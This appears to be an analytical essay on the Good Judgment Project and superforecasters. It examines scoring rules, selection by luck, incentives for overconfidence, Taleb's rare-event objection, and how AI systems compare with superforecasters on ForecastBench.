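The project is often said to have beaten intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. The claim goes back at least to David Ignatius's November 1, 2013 Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*. Ignatius, who cited a participant in the project but did not name a study, wrote that the "top forecasters" had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications.

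People usually support the claim with a later analysis by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA program manager, and colleagues. It covers 139 questions that ran from fall 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, point out that fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. He may have seen the previous year's results, but they do not know whether he did.

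Goldstein's team compared two ways of combining forecasts. The "all surveys logit" algorithm weighted and extremized the forecasts of the project's volunteers. In the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, analysts traded on the outcomes and the price served as the forecast. The algorithm's Brier score was 0.15, about 35% lower than the market's 0.23.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin object in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that this comparison changes both the forecasters and the method of combining their forecasts. The project also ran a prediction market for its own volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 35% therefore probably came from the algorithm, and combining the analysts' forecasts in the same way might have closed some of the gap. This reading fits Tetlock's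 own account, quoted by Kokotajlo, in which the project beat the analysts' market by about as much as superforecasters beat the project's own market.

Goldstein's team also picked the algorithm after seeing the results, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. They replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, so picking it afterward is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

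Leech and Yagudin at first described the winners as superforecasters, as a 2017 paper from the project had. They corrected this after a reader pointed out that the algorithm drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment confirmed to them that the study had no superforecaster-only group.

The analysts were also a small, self-selected group who may have been better than their colleagues at numerical forecasting, as Mandel (2019) notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*. That would make the project's win more impressive. But they may also have been forecasting outside their specialties, so the result is poor evidence about experts in their own fields. Goldstein's data do show that forecasts from a large crowd without secret information, combined by a good algorithm,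 can outperform an internal market of analysts who have it.

### Easy questions

Standardizing corrects for the difficulty of a question but not for who chose to answer it. If mostly specialists answer a question on Zimbabwe, an ordinary forecaster who also answers it will look worse than on a question that everyone answers. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that almost 66% of the possible pairings of forecaster and question in the first three years had no forecast.

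Their remedy is item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare people who took different tests. In its basic form, the probability that a person answers an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's skill, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong performers from weak ones. Bo and colleagues adapted the model to Brier scores. Their estimate of a forecaster's skill gives more weight to questions where a is high, and little weight to surprises that good and bad forecasters both failed to predict.

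They tested it on 130 forecasters by using the first three years to predict Brier scores in the fourth. The new skill estimates explained 39% of the variation, only slightly more than the 37% explained by ordinary past Brier scores. An earlier model by Edgar Merkle and colleagues, which allows for questions becoming easier as their deadlines approach, explained only 7%. The 130 forecasters had answered nearly all of the questions studied, so question choice had little chance to distort their ordinary scores. In simulations where 80% of the forecasts were missing, in a pattern that depended on skill, the new model's estimates still had a correlation of 0.85 with true skill. Item response models may therefore be more useful for people who answer few questions than the test on real forecasters suggests.

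### Late answers and questions that close early

Filling in the group's score still rewards waiting, because the group improves as news comes in. For each day without a forecast, Schuler and colleagues would instead give a person the score for spreading probability evenly, which is 0.50 on a yes-or-no question. They would also count later days more heavily, because they consider mistakes less excusable when more is known. In the simplest version, day 2 counts twice as much as day 1, day 3 three times as much, and so on. In the 100-day example, the early forecaster then scores 0.10 and the late one 0.41.

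Their case for the extra weighting is weaker than their case for counting missing days. In their simulations, the weighted score tracked true skill more consistently than the alternatives, but they assumed that skilled forecasters tend to answer earlier. When they removed the assumed links between skill and behaviour, the advantage disappeared. On real data from 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, the scores that counted missing days agreed closely with one another whatever the weights, but much less closely with the ordinary score.

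In the experiment on training and teams, Schuler and colleagues found that both improved the ordinary score slightly, but neither had a statistically significant effect on any score that counted missing days. This conflicts with Mellers and colleagues' finding that the benefits remained after an adjustment for timing. Because Schuler and colleagues ran many tests, they set a very strict threshold for significance and could have missed small effects. Still, their result makes it less certain that training and teamwork help people forecast well from the day a question opens.

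A different timing problem arises when a question closes as soon as the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that a related score stops being proper in this situation, and Leech and Yagudin apply the objection to the tournament's mean daily Brier score. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening on day 10 of a 100-day question and no chance on any other day. A forecaster says p for ten days and, if nothing has happened, 0% from then on. If the event happens, the question closes and she scores 2(1 − p)². If it doesn't, the 90 easy days dilute her early error to 0.2p². Her expected score is

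0.1 × 2(1 − p)² + 0.9 × 0.2p²

This is lowest when p is about 53%, although she believes the chance is 10%. Most real questions spread the risk over many days, which should make the distortion smaller. If we divide by the planned 100 days in both cases and count the days after the event as errors of 0, 10% is the best forecast again.

### Ranking events instead of scoring probabilities

Tetlock and colleagues report that Mark Steyvers and colleagues, from one of the rival programs, argued for replacing the Brier score with the area under the curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. It uses only the order of the forecasts. The forecaster in the earlier example, who gave ten events either 80% or 20%, has an area of 0.80. She would have the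 same area if she had said 100% and 0%, or 60% and 40%, but either choice would worsen her Brier score.

The area under the ROC curve suits a decision-maker who wants to choose a threshold for raising an alarm and needs to know how many false alarms to expect. It also suits a team that plans to recalibrate its forecasters' numbers with an algorithm. But it gives forecasters no reason to state the probabilities they believe, since halving every forecast leaves the area unchanged.

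## Superforecasters: choosing people by their Brier rank

After the tournament's first year, the Good Judgment Project took the five best forecasters from each of its twelve experimental conditions, called these 60 people superforecasters, and put them into five teams of twelve. They made up 2.7% of the 2,246 people who had started the year, though Mellers and colleagues describe them as the top 2%.

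The 60 people chosen as superforecasters were not exactly the 60 most accurate. Each condition supplied its top five, so someone who placed sixth in a condition with trained teams could be left out despite having a better score than the best untrained forecaster working alone. But the rule kept the elite teams from filling up with people who owed their scores to training and teammates.

Three of the twelve conditions were prediction markets, and 15 of the original 60 superforecasters came from them. Traders buy and sell contracts instead of stating probabilities, so they are normally ranked by earnings, which depend on the size of their bets as well as their accuracy. Mellers and colleagues do not explain how they ranked the traders. The usual description of superforecasters as the people with the best Brier scores may therefore fit only 45 of the 60.

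### Did their accuracy last?

People picked for an exceptionally good result usually do worse the next time, because part of the result was luck. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this regression to the mean in the second year. In forecasts made during a question's first week, superforecasters' Brier scores averaged 0.25, compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams with probability training. In the last week they averaged 0.07, compared with 0.16. Superforecasters were better calibrated than the trained teams, but much of their advantage came from better discrimination. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports that the group showed no regression to the mean for two years in a row.

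Superforecasters also worked much harder. On average, they answered 95 questions and made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of regular teams answered 61 and made 1.6 per question. Frequent updating lowers a mean daily Brier score, but it can't explain much of a lead that already existed in the first week.

Kokotajlo's post for AI Impacts collects further figures from *Superforecasting*. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was about 0.65 across all forecasters. Doug Lorch, the best individual in the second year, scored 0.14. Someone would score about the same by putting 92.5% on one side of every yes-or-no question and being right 92.5% of the time. Over the whole tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days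 ahead.

These figures are consistent only if something improved the superforecasters' scores after their selection. With a correlation of 0.65, a group chosen for its good scores should lose about a third of its lead by the following year. If scores followed a bell curve, only about 27% of the top 2% would stay there. The superforecasters kept their whole lead, and 70% of them remained superforecasters.

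The elite teams are the most likely cause. Mellers and colleagues compare putting the best people together to a "steroid injection" and write that team members communicated and worked far more than expected. The 2015 paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". It is hard to say how much selection and teaming each contributed, because the project moved all of its chosen forecasters into elite teams and left no equally good group in the ordinary conditions for comparison.

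The correlation of 0.65 is better evidence of lasting differences between people, since few of the forecasters it covers were ever in an elite team. It still reflects more than talent, because people stayed in their first-year condition if it continued into the second year. Those who had training and a team in the first year therefore usually had both in the second. People who updated often in one year probably also did so in the next.

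According to *Superforecasting*, the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster is "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, which the book rates as roughly three times as powerful as intelligence. Kokotajlo looked for data behind this comparison and found none. He also found no definition of perpetual beta that would let anyone measure it.

The book reports that ordinary teams' aggregate forecasts beat the crowd's by about 10%, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If these margins multiply, superforecaster teams' Brier scores were 39% to 50% lower than the crowd's.

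### How much luck is in a rank?

A forecaster can reach the top of a large field by luck, and the larger the field, the more likely somebody will. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament of 300 contestants and 100 yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities he had set. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

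The best contestants all state nearly the true probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their errors vary, and a few happen to err towards what actually occurs. Suppose every event is a coin toss. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.50. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 0.52, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so about 15 out of 100 such people would beat the perfect forecaster.

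The paradox fades when nobody is close to the true probabilities. When typical errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, better contestants won more often, although fewer of the winners came from the very best than one might guess. Comparisons between two people were much more reliable. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 20 points 92% of the time.

Aldous points out that his model assumes contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them can score well by luck. The project also wanted 60 good forecasters, so it mattered little whether the person in first place was the best of them.

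Bowen (2022), in *Bayesian ranking and selection*, notes that if all forecasters were equally skilled, 98% of the people in the top 2% would be there by mistake. Using the project's data, Bowen took the 842 people who had answered at least half of the first year's questions, averaged each person's Brier scores, and used the variation in those scores to work out the range of ranks each person might truly hold. Even at only 80% confidence, the top scorer's range extended beyond 200th place, and the person in the middle of the table could have been one of the best or one of the worst.

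This method probably overstates the uncertainty. The ranges have to be right for all 842 people at once, a much stricter requirement than being right about the top scorer. Bowen also treats the luck in different people's scores as independent, although they were answering many of the same questions. A surprise that hurts everyone's score, such as the stabbing in the East Asian seas, does little to change their order.

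Suppose chance gives each of two forecasters' averages a standard deviation of 0.04. If the averages are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.057. If their correlation is 0.8, that figure falls to 0.025, and a gap that looked like noise may be good evidence of skill. Bowen also used raw averages, so differences in which questions people chose added variation that standardized scores would have removed. However, treating questions as independent understates the role of chance. Forecasts about the same crisis tend to go wrong together, so 100 questions contain less information than 100 unrelated ones would.

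Bowen also found, more encouragingly, that the data are good enough to pick 2% of the forecasters for a team in which 80% of members truly belong in the top 10%.

A rough calculation from the year-to-year correlation supports this conclusion. If 65% of the variation in one year's scores comes from lasting differences between people, the rest is luck, and both follow bell curves, then about 43% of the people who score in the top 2% are truly in the top 2%, about 85% are truly in the top 10%, and nearly all are better than average. The top scorer among 842 people would almost certainly be in the true top 200. Being named a superforecaster after one year is therefore weak evidence that a particular person is among the best 2%, but 60 people chosen this way are very likely to be well above average as a group.

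Finding such people is slow because it means waiting for questions to resolve. To speed this up, Pavel Atanasov, Ezra Karger and Tetlock (2025) propose also grading forecasts on open questions by how close they are to the crowd's aggregate forecast. The method's weakness is that someone who is right when the crowd is wrong looks like a poor forecaster until the question resolves.

### Why ranking rewards overconfidence

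Forecasters who want to finish first can gain by exaggerating their forecasts, as MacKay saw in his football contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites the Good Judgment Project as an example, because its top 2% received a title and a paid trip to a superforecaster conference.

Their example has two forecasters and one event. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance, and she knows that Bob will say 90%. If she says 80%, she beats him only when the event doesn't happen, which by her estimate is 20% of the time. If she says 95%, she beats him whenever it does happen, which is 80% of the time. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.32 to 0.365 but quadruples her chance of winning.

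Andrew Landgraf played this way when he won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to forecast college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give a strict incentive for honesty if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance. With two forecasters, Ann's chance of winning would be

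1/2 + (Bob's Brier score − Ann's Brier score)/4

Her chance of winning now depends directly on her own Brier score, so she does best by stating her belief. By her own estimate, she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she states her true belief of 80%, and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. But a lottery on one event hardly favours the better forecaster, so Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

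The Good Judgment Project did not use such a lottery, but the temptation to exaggerate probably did limited damage. The superforecasters were better calibrated than everyone else in the second year, whereas they should have been badly calibrated if the selection had mainly rewarded lucky overconfidence.

### Taleb's objection: rare events with enormous costs

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, objects to the yes-or-no questions used in forecasting tournaments. A question about whether a war will start doesn't measure how many people the war might kill. In finance, war and epidemics, a few extreme events can account for most of the total harm, so a person can be right on nearly every question and still be ruined by a wrong answer about one extreme event. Taleb and Tetlock set out this distinction between whether an event happens and how much harm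 it does in a 2013 paper. Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo used it to argue against forecasting tournaments in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2022).

The Brier score barely penalizes small errors in the probabilities of rare events, even when the stakes are large. Suppose a disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a 1% chance of happening, and a forecaster says 0.1%. She has understated the expected loss by $9 billion, but her expected Brier score is only 0.00016 worse than if she had said 1%. No tournament of a few hundred questions could detect the difference. The IARPA questions were especially unsuited to detecting it, because the organizers tried to avoid very unlikely events.

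Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2023) that their program aimed to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, not to measure extreme risks. Testing whether it helped required questions that would resolve soon. They see the two approaches as complementary, since tournaments are meant to find people who can detect events without raising many false alarms, while Taleb wants warnings of catastrophe even if most prove false. They add that someone who demands costly precautions against one catastrophe and not another is already making a rough judgment about probabilities. But they concede that nobody knows how much their methods improve forecasts of rare, high-impact events.

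Taleb's main point holds despite that concession. A superforecaster's record is evidence of how well they forecast moderately likely events over months. In his study of experts, Tetlock weighted the scores for errors with serious consequences, but such weighting cannot show how well someone forecasts events with those consequences when almost none of them occur.

### Superforecasters and AI systems on ForecastBench

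Superforecasters have since become the standard that developers of AI forecasting systems try to match. ForecastBench, the benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes its "dataset questions" from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and its "market questions" from public forecasting platforms. The human scores date from a single round in July 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered later questions, so the benchmark adjusts all Brier scores for question difficulty.

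It reports the results as a Brier Index, on which higher is better. On the 0-to-2 scale, the formula is

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(Brier score/2))

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was a proper scoring rule. They withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out that on a single question the index is just the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The rankings did not change, because the index gives the same order as average Brier scores.

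In March 2026, superforecasters led AI systems by 70.6 to 67.9, and a straight-line projection had the AI systems catching up in May 2027. But in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall that month, at 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Cassi's system had passed it on market questions, though, and by August 11 led on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6.

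Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that this amounts to parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's own experiments lend this objection some support, since they found that teams and updating improve accuracy. The company also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

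However, copying market prices can't explain Cassi's lead. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a system that repeated the price it was shown would score about 70.9 on market questions, and one that used the more recent price from the day forecasts were due would score about 72.3. The superforecasters had also seen market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median showed good evidence of beating it, and even their results were not significant after correcting for the number of entries tested.

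Dominus also found that a forecaster's index can change even if their forecasts stay the same. On market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, adds back the market's average score over all questions, and converts the result to an index. The superforecasters' lead over the market on their 57 resolved questions has stayed at 0.035, but their index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because newer questions raised the market's average score.

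The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus has kept testing people and AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.
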